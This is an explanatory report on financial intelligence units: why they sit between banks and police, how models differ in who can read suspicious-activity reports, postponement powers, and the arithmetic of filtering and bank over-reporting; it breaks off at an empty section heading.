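# Financial intelligence units as buffers between banks and police, and what their record implies for vetting cloud compute customers

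## What is a financial intelligence unit, and why does it stand between banks and police?

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is the national office that receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other businesses, analyses them, and passes the results to police and prosecutors. Its main purpose is to fight money laundering, the disguising of money from crimes such as drug dealing, fraud or bribery so that it can be spent like honest income. FIUs also work on terrorist financing, where the money may come from legal sources and only its purpose is criminal. Most countries now have an FIU. Some governments put theirs inside the police or the prosecution service, while others put it outside so that someone would check a bank's suspicion before it became a police matter.

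### What banks must report

The system depends on businesses that see money move. Banks were the first businesses legally required to report, and they still file most reports. Legislators later added other reporting entities, including casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and, with many exceptions, lawyers and accountants.

A reporting entity files a suspicious activity report (SAR), to use the American name, when it suspects that a customer or transaction is linked to crime. International standards call this a suspicious transaction report. Suspicion is a low standard. The IMF and World Bank's *Financial Intelligence Units* (2004), a handbook for governments setting up such offices, cites an American legal dictionary that defines it as an apprehension of something wrong "based only on slight or no evidence". Some countries require more, such as a "founded" suspicion in Switzerland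 or reasonable grounds in Australia. But banks are not supposed to investigate beyond the basic facts, and legislators want few criminal transactions to go unreported, so the handbook expects a large proportion of SARs to turn out, on analysis, to have no link to crime.

A bank must file a threshold report whenever a transaction exceeds a set amount or is of a set type, whether or not anyone finds it odd. In 2004 the cash threshold in the United States, Canada and Australia was 10,000 of each country's own dollars, and Australia also required a report of every international wire transfer. American institutions filed more than 12 million currency reports in fiscal year 2002. Analysts usually give threshold reports lower priority than SARs and use them mainly to trace money once something else has aroused suspicion.

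Two legal rules apply when a bank files a SAR. First, the bank may not tell the customer, who could then move the money or spoil the investigation. Breaking this rule is called "tipping off". Second, the law lifts the bank's usual duty of confidentiality for reports to the FIU and protects anyone who reports in good faith from claims for damages. In some countries, an employee who otherwise breaches that duty commits a crime. Belgium's version of the protection rules out civil, criminal and disciplinary proceedings. The Dutch version, as the IMF and World Bank described it in 2004, was narrower because a bank could still be liable if, considering all the circumstances, it plausibly should not have reported.

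### One report, from clerk to prosecutor

The core functions of every FIU are to receive reports, analyse them and disseminate the results. An invented case shows what each function involves. It is set in a country whose FIU is separate from the police and whose cash threshold is 10,000.

A bank clerk notices that a florist has deposited 9,000 in cash on each of four days within two weeks, at three different branches, and has then wired nearly all of it to a trading company abroad. The clerk tells the bank's compliance officer, who looks at the know-your-customer check, the bank's record of who the customer is, who owns the business and what the account is for. According to that record, the shop expected to take in about 6,000 a month. None of this proves wrongdoing, and the bank has no threshold report to file because no single deposit reached 10,000. The officer files a suspicious activity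 report (SAR) with the account details and the reasons for the suspicion, without telling the florist.

The FIU receives the SAR and enters it in its database. Even this step is useful, because the FIU can see what all the banks have reported, which no single bank can do.

The analyst first breaks the SAR into names, addresses and telephone numbers and compares each with the unit's existing records. The florist's telephone number appears in a SAR about a car dealer, which another bank filed two years ago and nobody pursued at the time. (Many units keep such "sleeping data", as the IMF and World Bank call it, for this purpose.) The analyst then searches the company register, tax and customs records, police files and vehicle registrations. Where the law permits, the analyst can also question the florist's bank, or other banks that never filed a report, and can ask a foreign FIU who owns the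 trading company.

The handbook calls this gathering of facts tactical analysis. In operational analysis, the analyst forms hypotheses about what the suspect is doing. One common technique is a financial profile, which compares a person's spending with the income they can account for. (Units also do strategic analysis, which covers trends rather than individual cases.) If the florist and the car dealer share an address, the dealer has a conviction for drug trafficking, and the florist's tax returns explain only a tenth of the cash, the suspicion has some substance.

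The FIU therefore makes a disclosure, in which it selects from its findings and sends them to the police or, in some legal systems, directly to the prosecutor. By then the original SAR may be a small part of the file. The police investigate with powers that most FIUs outside the police lack, such as searching and seizing evidence, and the prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. Some countries bar SARs from court proceedings, so investigators there must prove the same facts with other evidence.

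If the records had shown that the florist had just sold a second shop for cash, the analyst would have closed the file. The SAR would have stayed in the database, and if the police had no access to it, no detective would have come across the florist's name. An FIU may also receive reports faster than its analysts can read them. It then works through them by priority, and some wait months or years for a match with a later report. So if an FIU did not forward a SAR, that does not mean an analyst read it and found it harmless.

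### How the units arose and what the standard requires

The first few FIUs date from the early 1990s. The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking had made the proceeds of crime a target of policy, but police had little access to financial information. Governments turned to banks for reports, and then needed a central office to process them. No international model for such an office existed, so each country built one to fit its own administration, which is a large part of why the units differ so much.

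Representatives of these offices first met in Brussels on 9 June 1995 and founded the Egmont Group as an informal forum for exchanging information about laundered money, which crosses borders easily. The offices were then called "financial disclosure units", according to *The Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units* by FinCEN, the American FIU and a founding member. The group had 94 members in 2004. In July 2026 it admitted the units of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar and Rwanda, bringing the total to 186, according to the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026).

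Formal standards came after the practice. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the rules against money laundering, issued its first recommendations in 1990. Under these, banks were expected to pay attention to suspicious transactions but not required to report them. Reporting became the international standard in 1996, and the FATF added explicit recommendations on FIUs in 2003. The FATF (2012) adopted the current recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026.

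Its Recommendation 29 requires every country to have an FIU as the national centre for receiving and analysing SARs and other information relevant to money laundering, the crimes behind it and the financing of terrorism, and for disseminating the results. The FIU must be able to get further information from reporting entities and must have timely access to the financial, administrative and police records it needs. Under an interpretive note, which the Egmont Group (2025) reproduces in its charter and makes binding on members, analysis should add value to what the banks have sent. A unit may analyse every report or only a selection, and software may help but cannot fully replace human judgment. Dissemination should be "selective", so that the police can concentrate on relevant cases. When the police ask for information, the FIU still decides whether to analyse or hand over anything.

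That last rule is an example of operational independence, an FIU's freedom to decide without outside direction what to analyse and what to pass on. The note expressly allows a government to establish its FIU inside an existing authority, so the unit need not be organisationally separate from the police, but its core functions must remain distinct from those of its host. The note's section on dissemination does not settle whether a police officer may search the unit's database directly. The section on confidentiality requires limited access to the FIU's information and computer systems but does not specify who may have access.

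In November 2025, Egmont's members revised their charter to include eighteen independence requirements. According to the EAG, a regional anti-laundering body for Eurasia, these had previously existed only as internal guidance. A unit must be able to set its own analytical priorities, close its own cases, and choose who receives its intelligence and in what form. A unit inside a larger agency must also have its own servers and premises that only its staff may enter, and it must control who can access its systems, including anyone from the parent agency. Existing members have until 30 November 2028 to comply, and the group will not sanction them before then if they can show that they are working on it. The requirements are therefore a goal, and one cannot infer from them how any particular unit operates today. The group's *News and Events* page lists new guidance on independence from 2 November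 2026.

### The argument for a buffer

None of these rules explains why a government would want an office between banks and police when banks could send financial information directly to the police. The 2004 handbook gives the classic answer, which starts from the bank's position.

A bank that notices an odd transaction usually has no hard evidence of a crime and knows little beyond its customer's account. The IMF and World Bank argue that a bank will hesitate if it must take its suspicion directly to the police, because the suspicion may turn into an accusation based on a misreading of the facts. Banks are also aware of how a standing link with the police would look to their clients. An FIU outside the police removes some of this discomfort. It is a neutral and technically competent office that checks the bank's suspicion against sources the bank cannot see, and sends the case to the police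 only if the suspicion holds up. Banks report more readily because they know that any case the police receive will rest on the FIU's analysis rather than on their own limited information.

The handbook does not present this as the only sensible arrangement. Governments that saw the FIU mainly as a tool for investigators placed it with the investigators. The handbook also lists the buffer's drawbacks: police may freeze money or arrest a suspect later than they could have, the unit usually lacks the legal powers to obtain evidence, and an office under a ministry is closer to politicians unless it is truly independent. The Council of Europe's *Financial Intelligence Units* describes FIUs in general as intermediaries between the private sector and law enforcement, with analysis as their added value. The Egmont Group's *Financial Intelligence Units* sets out four models but applies the label "buffer"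 only to the administrative one, an authority separate from police and courts.

The argument runs together three jobs that are worth keeping apart, because a unit can do one of them well and another badly.

Filtering means sorting reports so that the police receive the ones worth their time. Some filtering is unavoidable when the law requires banks to report on slight evidence, because most reports will concern innocent activity. The sorting doesn't have to be done by an outside body, since a police unit could apply the same tests to the same reports.

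Limiting who sees customer data is a separate task, which depends heavily on where the FIU is housed and how the law is worded. An FIU can choose its disclosures carefully and still protect nobody's privacy if detectives can read the raw SARs at will. It can also keep its database closed but forward nearly everything in it. Countries also differ in the purposes for which an FIU may share data. In 2004 Belgian law allowed the FIU to send prosecutors only cases of money laundering and terrorist financing. Slovenia began in 2001 with a similar restriction to money laundering, but within a year its parliament had added corruption, criminal association and every crime that carries a prison sentence of five years or more. South Africa's unit could supply investigators, the tax authorities and the intelligence service at their request. Because these limits are set by statute, a legislature can widen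 them after the banks have handed over the data.

A buffer may also make banks more willing to cooperate. Reporting is compulsory, and a bank can lose its licence for persistent failure, but a reluctant bank can still hold back because suspicion is a judgment, and it is hard to prove that a particular clerk should have been suspicious. The IMF and World Bank themselves advise supervisors to look for patterns of non-reporting and to give less weight to single decisions. How much a buffer helps is less clear. Immunity already protects the bank from lawsuits, and the ban on tipping off means that the customer should not learn of the report from the bank. The remaining deterrent is mostly the fear of setting the police on an innocent client and of seeming to work for them. The handbook reports that banks often prefer FIUs of the administrative type, but it has no figures on whether they then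 report more, or better.

Lawyers have objected more strongly than banks for the same reason. Their associations in many countries opposed any duty to report on clients, and Canada's government repealed the rule for lawyers in 2003 after a series of court challenges. Belgium kept the duty, but a lawyer there reports to the head of the bar association, who forwards the report to the FIU only if it meets the legal conditions.

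## What are the four models, and do they determine who reads the reports?

The IMF and World Bank sort FIUs into four models by where each unit sits in the state: administrative, law-enforcement, judicial and hybrid. Their 2004 handbook gives examples of 27 countries and territories with administrative units, 11 with law-enforcement units, four with hybrids and two with judicial units. Some have since changed, including Germany's unit, which has moved out of the police, and the Dutch unit, which was listed as administrative and is now a hybrid. The model names are a poor guide to who ends up reading a bank's report, even though the Egmont Group reserves the word "buffer" for the administrative model.

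### Where the unit sits and what it can do

An administrative FIU sits outside the police and the courts, most often in a finance ministry, a central bank or a financial regulator. A few stand alone, such as Belgium's, which the banks and other reporting entities fund directly. A SAR takes the same route as the one about the florist, and stops at the unit unless the analysts can substantiate it. Most governments that chose this model also limited the unit to receiving, analysing and passing on reports, and usually set narrow limits on what it may disclose. Such units are nicknamed "closed-box" FIUs, according to the handbook.

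Slovenia's unit is a small office in the finance ministry. In 2003 it received 79 SARs and more than 33,000 threshold reports on large cash transactions and on cash and securities crossing the border. Four employees and an assistant handled the SARs, about twenty per employee that year, so they had time to read every one.

According to the IMF and World Bank, the buffer model may reassure banks and makes it easy to exchange information with foreign FIUs of every type. The handbook lists delay, weak powers and closeness to politicians as drawbacks. *Financial Intelligence Units Working With Law Enforcement Authorities and Prosecutors* (Stroligo, Hsu and Kouts, 2018) adds a drawback inherent in the design, which is that a buffer between banks and police also creates an institutional gap between the people who analyse the reports and the people who investigate crimes. It says that cooperation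 across this gap could improve drastically in many countries.

A law-enforcement FIU is part of a police force or a similar agency. For many governments this was the easiest way to start, because the agency already had staff, computers and legal powers. Analysts receive the SAR and work on it close to the detectives who may take up the case. The unit normally has its host's powers, including freezing transactions and seizing assets, and judges supervise their use as they do any other police action. It can also draw on criminal intelligence and police networks such as Interpol.

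Investigators can use what the unit receives in any investigation. The IMF and World Bank count this as an advantage but also as a drawback, because a bank may be reluctant to report possible money laundering if the report could be used to investigate an unrelated crime. Police officers may lack the financial expertise to talk to bankers on equal terms, and they tend to care more about investigations than about prevention. Units of this type also do not usually receive threshold reports, and they usually have to open a formal investigation before they can get further records from a bank. An administrative analyst may therefore see more financial data than a police analyst, at least early on.

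A judicial FIU usually belongs to the public prosecutor's office. The model suits countries with a continental legal tradition, where prosecutors are part of the judiciary and direct criminal investigations. The SAR goes to the prosecutor's office, whose staff make or supervise the first inquiries. If these confirm the suspicion, the office can open an investigation and freeze accounts, search premises, and question or detain people without waiting for another agency. The handbook suggests that this works well where bank secrecy is so strong that banks will cooperate only if there is a direct link to judicial authorities. Judicial units are also usually freer from political interference. But they share most of the drawbacks of police units and may have trouble exchanging information with foreign FIUs of other types.

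Luxembourg and Cyprus were the two judicial examples in 2004. Luxembourg's unit, the Cellule de Renseignement Financier, could prosecute its own cases, so strictly speaking it did not transmit files for prosecution. It could also block a transaction without any time limit, which none of the eleven other units in the handbook's comparison could do. A Luxembourg bank therefore reported its suspicions directly to an office that could bring charges. The prosecutors may have checked those suspicions very carefully, but no separate body did so first. The name "judicial" also does not establish what the police could see, since a government can put its FIU in the prosecutor's office and still set up a specialised police service for financial investigations.

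Hybrid units combine parts of the other models to try to get the advantages of each. Some combine the powers of customs officers and police, and some arose when a government merged two agencies that had both worked on money laundering. A report's path depends on which parts a unit combines. In 2004, for instance, the Danish and Norwegian units could prosecute their own cases, as Luxembourg's could. Hybrid and administrative units can also be hard to tell apart, because some units listed as administrative had staff from police forces or regulators who kept their home agency's powers while working there.

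### Who can search the database

The IMF and World Bank call their classification arbitrary "to a certain degree", and their lists show this. Jersey and Guernsey are listed both as law-enforcement units and as hybrids. The United States, Australia and Canada are all listed as administrative, although American and Australian agencies can search the reports themselves and Canadian police cannot. A later chapter of their handbook describes FinCEN, the American unit, as an example of a national "storehouse" of financial information with programmes that give law-enforcement agencies access, so the administrative type includes units that are open to police as well as units that are closed to them.

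Classifying FIUs by how outside investigators gain access to the reports is more useful for understanding what a buffer withholds.

Some units allow direct access, letting staff of outside agencies search the raw reports themselves. A detective can enter a name and read what the bank wrote, even if no FIU analyst has opened that report. The unit can still decide who gets an account, hide certain reports and log the searches. It loses much of this control under bulk access, where another agency receives a copy of all or much of the database and searches it on its own systems.

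Other units keep the database closed and release only disclosures, so analysts choose which people police learn about and what information they see. Police can also ask the unit about a suspect. As Stroligo and colleagues read the FATF's recommendations, investigators' power to request data covers only investigations of money laundering, the crimes behind it and terrorist financing. A closed database makes an analyst's mistake hard for anyone else to correct.

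Other units sort the incoming reports and forward selected ones in full. The police receive the bank's own account, including its guesses and the names of people who merely appear in the customer's transactions. Forwarding a report takes less work than writing an analysis, so a unit can handle more reports. But it does little to protect the people named in the forwarded reports, and how much it helps the police depends on how well the unit chooses which reports to send.

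The two classifications do not line up:

| Country | Model in 2004 | How outside investigators get the reports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Administrative | They search the database |
| Australia | Administrative | They search the database |
| Canada | Administrative | The unit sends selected disclosures |
| Netherlands | Administrative | The unit chooses which reports to forward |
| Germany | Law-enforcement | The unit chooses which reports to forward |
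| United Kingdom | Law-enforcement | They search most of the database, and the unit sends out the most sensitive reports |
| Luxembourg | Judicial | In 2004 the unit could prosecute without passing the case on |

A unit can also mix these methods, as the British one does.

### The British unit

The United Kingdom's FIU (UKFIU) is part of the National Crime Agency, which pursues serious and organised crime. In 2003 the unit belonged to a forerunner of that agency and received about 100,000 reports. In the twelve months to March 2025 it received 866,616, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Banks, building societies, payment firms and similar businesses filed about 86 per cent of them. Solicitors filed 2,194, and estate and letting agents filed 890.

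Each SAR goes into a central database, which holds more than 4.5 million, according to the National Crime Agency's guidance page *Suspicious Activity Reports*. The unit identifies the most sensitive reports and sends them to the organisations that should investigate. In 2024–25, for example, it sent 1,101 to counter-terrorism police, about one in 790 of those it had received. It makes the rest available to law-enforcement bodies over a secure channel, except for certain sensitive categories. An officer in a local force can therefore look up a name without waiting for an analyst in London to pass on a report.

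Many people have this access. UKFIU's magazine, *SARs in Action* (2026), reported that more than 1,600 officials were using a new search service by May 2026. The unit had by then opened the service to every organisation that already had permission to use SARs, including police forces and at least one government department. Older systems still run alongside it, and one of them, Arena, gained 1,686 registrants in 2023–24, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* (2024). Adding the figures would probably count many people twice, but direct access is clearly a routine tool for investigators in Britain.

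They also use it for much more than money laundering. The same SAR can tell the tax authority about undeclared income and local police about a theft, and the National Crime Agency says SARs have helped officers locate sex offenders and trace murder suspects. According to the IMF and World Bank, such wide use may make banks reluctant to report. British reporting has grown more than eightfold since 2003, but this does not refute the worry, because British banks have strong reasons to file whatever they think of the readers. Staff who fail to report when the law requires it can go to prison for up to five years, and a valid SAR can protect the bank from a charge of money laundering. The number of reports also does not show how candid or useful they are.

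The volume of reports is an argument for letting outside investigators search them. In 2004 the British unit had 120 staff, or one for about every 830 reports, while Slovenia's had one for every twenty. If a unit that busy were the only office allowed to read the reports, many would go unread. Direct access lets a detective who already has a suspect find the one report that matters. But it also makes millions of reports that rest only on a bank's suspicion available to police before anyone has checked them, which a buffer was supposed to prevent.

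The UKFIU also shows how working closely with the police can help a unit's own casework. Since 2020 it has posted a team to the regional organised-crime units across England and Wales to look for SARs that could start or advance an investigation. By the UKFIU's count, the team has caused or been instrumental in almost 150 arrests, with 40 convictions so far and £5.8 million in recovered assets. The unit doesn't compare these results with what regional detectives would have found by searching for themselves, so it is hard to say how much the analysts added. Still, Stroligo, Hsu and Kouts found this kind of cooperation lacking where analysts and investigators work in separate institutions.

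### Delay and the power to postpone a transaction

The most serious practical objection to an administrative unit is that suspects can move money before a court freezes it. Suppose the florist in the earlier example orders a wire transfer abroad and the bank reports it before sending the money. The analysts need time to check the suspicion, and a prosecutor then needs time to persuade a judge to freeze the account. By then the money may have passed through three other countries. A police unit could in principle step in sooner.

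The usual reply is to give the FIU its own power to postpone a transaction. The unit orders the bank to hold the payment for a limited period, which gives its analysts time to finish their check and other authorities time to seek a longer freeze. Both administrative and police units can have this power. Slovenia's administrative unit could stop a transaction for 72 hours in 2004. Among the other countries that the IMF and World Bank compared, the limit was two hours in Croatia, 12 hours in France, 48 hours in Poland and two working days in Belgium, where the unit needed a prosecutor's authorisation to extend the hold. In Thailand it was three days on probable cause and up to ten if there was evidence of laundering. The handbook warns that a much longer hold could harm the bank's relationship with its customer and raise questions about the customer's fundamental rights.

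Some governments gave the FIU only partial power to suspend transactions. Italy's unit could do so only when another authority, such as the anti-mafia bureau or the finance police, asked it to. In Bulgaria, the unit's director started the process, but the finance minister signed the order.

The best evidence on how units use the power to postpone transactions comes from a joint World Bank and Egmont Group survey. For *Suspending Suspicious Transactions*, Stroligo, Intscher and Davis-Crockwell (2013) sent 58 questions to 134 FIUs in May 2011 and received answers from 88, with European units the largest group. Of these, 62 had the power to postpone. Seventeen of the 62 never used it from 2008 to 2010, and another ten used it one to three times. In 2010 the 54 units that gave figures issued 1,412 orders, and six of them accounted for 62 per cent. The other 48 averaged about eleven orders each.

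The survey did not establish why so many units don't use their power to postpone transactions. But Stroligo and colleagues note that banks report the vast majority of suspicious transactions only after carrying them out, which must explain much of it. A clerk often cannot see that a payment is odd until it forms part of a pattern, and the bank then needs time to investigate. In the florist's case, the bank filed its report after nearly all the money had gone abroad, so a power to postpone transactions would not have brought it back. The reply to the objection therefore works only for reports that arrive while the money is still in the bank. In every other case the police wait as long as the analysts take, and the best remedy is to shorten the queue of reports awaiting analysis.

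Officials who run FIUs disagree about whether a unit should have the power to stop payments at all. Supporters argue that the FIU hears from the bank first, can search more sources than most agencies and already deals with both banks and prosecutors, so it is the natural place to stop a payment. Opponents reply that urgent orders take analysts away from analysis and draw their attention to single payments when the large cases involve networks. A customer whose payment does not arrive may also guess the reason and move any other money the authorities have not yet found. Luxembourg's unit said in its report for 2001 and 2002 that it is sometimes better to let a criminal transaction go through so that an investigation can continue undisturbed.

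Postponement orders also raise a problem of fairness. A buffer is meant to check a bank's suspicion before the state acts on it, but the FIU may issue these coercive orders after only a superficial check. Only half of the orders in the survey lasted between two and five days, and the longest lasted six months or more. Only nine jurisdictions required anyone to inform the customer, and in 35 the law gave no right of appeal. Most had no provision for lifting an order early, even if the analysts found nothing wrong. Stroligo and colleagues also worry that police and prosecutors may ask the FIU for an order to get around the stricter rules for freezing assets themselves. They recommend that the law set out the grounds for an order and that the FIU alone decide whether to issue one. They could say little about the benefits because few units tracked what followed, and the figures they did receive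 showed that the sums finally confiscated were fairly low.

Britain handles timing differently. A bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the UKFIU for consent, which gives it a defence against a later charge of money laundering. The bank holds the money while it waits. The unit has seven working days to answer, and a refusal starts a further moratorium. According to National Crime Agency figures, reporting entities made 57,666 of these requests in 2024–25, about one for every fifteen SARs. CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by a regulator of lawyers, puts the average decision time at 2.8 days and the money denied to suspects through such requests at a record £382.6 million.

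The British requests are not directly comparable with the 1,412 postponement orders, since the unit grants many requests, while each order stops a payment. But the British method evidently brings far more pending transactions to the unit's attention, because banks have their own reason to report before they pay. The disadvantage is that the bank has to impose the delay itself. Stroligo and colleagues note that such arrangements are controversial, since such coercion should be the job of a public authority, and that they may discourage reporting.

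A case the UKFIU published in 2026 illustrates how directly a bank's suspicion can lead to state action. A bank's monitoring system flagged a customer's payments, and staff came to suspect that the customer was doing sex work without permission to work in Britain. They asked for proof of the right to work and received a passport with an expired entry stamp. The bank decided to close the account and asked the unit for consent to release the balance of more than £10,000. The unit sent the request to a law-enforcement agency, which had not previously heard of the customer. The agency obtained a court order freezing the account and eventually secured the forfeiture of more than £20,000 from several accounts.

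## How can one tell whether a unit filters well?

In the British forfeiture case, a bank's suspicion about one customer proved worth acting on, but one success can't show how well the unit sorted the hundreds of thousands of other reports it received. Comparing units requires at least five measures, and each is misleading on its own.

### Five measures

The pass-on rate is the share of reports received that an FIU forwards or uses in a disclosure. A low rate can come from careful selection or from having too few analysts to read the reports. Units can also count differently. If the disclosure about the florist draws on two SARs, one unit may record one disclosure and another two reports used. FIUs also send intelligence to recipients other than the police. According to MaltaToday's *Malta generates too few suspicious transaction reports, Europol says*, Malta's unit concluded 364 cases in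 2016 and sent 39 analytical reports to the police, about one for every nine cases. In other cases it sent intelligence to foreign FIUs, which would be left out of a rate based only on reports to the Maltese police.

Precision is the share of forwarded reports that concern crime. Police care about it because reports that don't concern crime waste their time. A unit can raise its precision by forwarding only the most obvious cases. Measuring precision also requires deciding which reports "concern crime". Counting convictions understates precision because prosecutors drop many cases for lack of evidence, while asking detectives whether a report was useful may overstate it.

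A miss is a report concerning crime that the FIU does not forward. A unit can avoid all misses by forwarding every report without filtering.

Delay is the time from when the unit receives a report to when the police get it. A unit that forwards everything unread also has a delay close to zero. An average over forwarded reports leaves out those still in the queue, so it can stay low while the backlog grows.

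Finally, one can count the people outside the unit who can search its raw reports, as a rough measure of how far it limits access to customer data. Counting agencies instead of people would understate access where the unit shares reports in bulk, because a single agency may let thousands of its staff search the copy. The count also leaves out officers who cannot search the database but receive whole reports from the unit.

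### The arithmetic of sorting

Suppose an FIU receives N reports, and a share p of them, the base rate, concern crime. The unit forwards a share s of these criminal reports and a share f of the innocent ones. Then:

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

misses = Np(1 − s)

The pass-on rate is the denominator of the first formula, ps + (1 − p)f. The table applies the formulas to four hypothetical units that each receive 100,000 reports, and all the inputs are assumed.

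| | Skilled filter | Random choice | Weak filter, more crime | Skilled filter, more crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | 2% | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Criminal reports forwarded (s) | 80% | 11.4% | 20% | 80% |
| Innocent reports forwarded (f) | 10% | 11.4% | 10.7% | 10% |
| Total forwarded | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,400 | 17,000 |
| Precision | 14% | 2% | 14% | 47% |
| Misses | 400 | 1,772 | 6,400 | 2,000 |

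With the skilled filter and a base rate of 2 per cent, 2,000 reports concern crime. The unit forwards 1,600 of them, along with 9,800 of the 98,000 innocent ones. About six out of seven reports that reach the police are innocent, even though the analysts have held back nine tenths of the innocent reports. Detectives might well complain, but if the unit picked 11,400 reports at random, the pass-on rate would be the same and only 2 per cent of them would concern crime.

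The skilled filter is eight times as likely to forward a criminal report as an innocent one, so the odds that a report concerns crime are eight times as high among forwarded reports as among incoming ones. At a base rate of 2 per cent, odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49, or 14 per cent. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the same filter turns odds of 1 to 9 into 8 to 9, or 47 per cent, only because the incoming reports are better. A country whose law requires a "founded" suspicion, as Switzerland's does, may therefore show higher precision than one that accepts slight evidence, even if its analysts are less able.

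### Why nobody knows the misses

An outsider cannot distinguish the skilled filter at a base rate of 2 per cent from the weak filter at 8 per cent. Both units forward 11,400 reports, of which 1,600 concern crime, but the skilled unit misses 400 reports of crime and the weak one misses 6,400. Even perfect records of what happened to every forwarded report would not reveal this difference, because it lies entirely in the reports that stayed in the database, which normally nobody investigates.

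An evaluator could investigate a random sample of the reports that the unit held back. In a sample of 1,000, four or five would concern crime in the skilled unit and about 72 in the weak one, so even a modest sample would distinguish them. But investigators would spend time on reports that looked unpromising, and people whom the analysts had decided not to refer to the police would face a police inquiry anyway. An easier method is to check whether the unit already had reports on people whom the police caught by other means. This gives only a minimum number of misses, because it leaves out every launderer who was never caught.

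Even a full investigation may not reveal whether someone laundered money. Laundering "almost never is self-revealing", according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Technologies for the Control of Money Laundering* (1995), a study for the US Congress. By contrast, when a fraudster copies a mobile phone number, the customer usually complains once the bill arrives, so the phone company learns which calls were fraudulent. The study adds that investigators may catch only the incompetent launderers. An estimate of s from known cases could therefore make a unit look much better than it is.

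### Screening by machine

Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether computers could detect money laundering among the roughly 700,000 wire transfers that passed through American systems each day. The office first estimated what share of the transfers involved laundering. It compared estimates of up to $300 billion laundered worldwide each year with about $500 trillion moved by wire in the United States, and arrived at 0.05 per cent, a figure it called highly uncertain.

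It then described a hypothetical program that classified 95 per cent of transfers correctly. Among 40,000 transfers, 20 would be illicit, and the program would catch 19 of them. It would also flag 1,999 legitimate transfers, so 99 per cent of its flags would be wrong. A program that was 99 per cent accurate would still flag 400 legitimate transfers along with the 20 illicit ones. In health insurance, where an industry association estimated that 10 per cent of claims contained some fraud, about two-thirds of the 95 per cent program's flags would be right.

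The office concluded that fully automatic screening of wire transfers was virtually impossible, but thought using computers to link records was more promising. FinCEN already had a system that had examined every report of a large cash transaction at least once since 1993. It grouped reports by person or account, despite misspelt names and changing addresses. The office thought banks were best placed to notice odd transactions and accounts. It thought FinCEN was best placed to notice suspicious businesses and rings of businesses, because it could combine data from many sources. This is a good reason to have a central unit, but not a reason to put it outside the police.

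Undetected laundering also makes it hard to train a program. If its builders label the known laundering cases as criminal and everything else as innocent, the undetected launderers are labelled innocent too, and the program learns to ignore them.

Current language models can read a bank's free-text account of a customer and match names spelt in different ways. A unit with too few analysts could therefore have every report read on the day it arrives, which should reduce delay. It is much harder to establish how many more reports of crime machine triage catches, because its developers need to know which of the reports the unit held back concerned crime. Testing the software against analysts' past decisions shows only how often its decisions match theirs, including when the analysts were wrong.

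A program that sorts SARs can tolerate a higher rate of false flags than one that watches raw payments, because bank staff have already done a first sort. At a base rate of 0.05 per cent, a program watching payments must wrongly flag fewer than one in 2,000 legitimate transfers for half its flags to be right. At the assumed base rate of 2 per cent for SARs, a program can wrongly flag about one in 50 and still be right half the time it flags one.

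### Why banks report too much

The quality of that first sort depends on how much reason the banks have to do it carefully. Suppose the banks in the main example send another 100,000 reports, none of which concerns crime. The base rate falls to 1 per cent, the same filter forwards 21,400 reports, and precision drops to 7.5 per cent. If the police can handle only 11,400, the unit must filter more strictly and will hold back reports of crime that it would previously have forwarded.

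*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) gives the best-known explanation of why banks do this, using an economic model of one transaction, one bank and a government. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it a signal that is right more often than wrong but never certain. It then decides whether to report. A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns little more than whether the bank reported. The government investigates, and if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

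Suppose 2 per cent of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right nine times in ten. A transaction that the signal marks as innocent still has about a 0.23 per cent chance of being laundering. If the government would uncover one in twenty unreported laundering transactions, the bank's risk of a fine for not reporting an innocent-looking transaction is about one in 8,840. If a report costs $100 in staff time, it is cheaper for the bank to report even these transactions once the fine exceeds $884,000. American regulators had by then fined Riggs Bank $25 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million. The comparison is loose because those fines were for failures in the banks' reporting procedures, not for one missed transaction, but fines of that size would still incline a compliance officer to report.

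Once the bank reports every transaction, its reports carry no information. The chance that a reported transaction is laundering is 2 per cent, the same as for any transaction. The government can no longer use the reports to target its investigations, so it prosecutes no more laundering than if the bank had reported nothing. The result is worse than having no fines, because the bank also pays for monitoring and paperwork.

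Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, or a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record. He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report. A fine must be high enough to make the bank monitor and low enough that it doesn't report everything, and if reports are too cheap, no fine satisfies both conditions. In symbols, with m the cost of monitoring, c the cost of a report, α the share of transactions that are laundering and δ the accuracy of the signal, a suitable fine exists only if

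m ≤ c(1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

With the numbers above, the condition holds only if monitoring costs at most 7.84 times as much as a report. A fee on reports can raise c, the cost of a report, until the condition holds. The government can return the money to the banks as a group, so that the fee changes their incentives but takes no money from them overall. The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more, which already makes it riskier for a bank not to report.

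The American record up to 2004 fits the model. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. But the series is short and covers only one country, and much else changed after the attacks of September 2001.

Studies of Italian banks disagree about whether pressure to report leads to needless reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led them to report more, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Research by dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues suggests that Italian bankers probably do file needless reports. Both could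 be right, since pressure may produce good and bad reports together. Outside banking, the more common problem is poor or scarce reporting. In its 2022 review of 59 country evaluations, the FATF found that banks filed reports in line with the country's risks in 72 per cent of cases, and estate agents in only 10 per cent.

The model does not include an FIU, which limits its implications for a buffer. A real SAR contains much more information than the fact that the bank reported, so a good filter can recover some of what over-reporting obscures. But if banks over-report because they fear fines, putting the FIU outside the police will not stop them.

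### Do banks report more willingly to a buffer?

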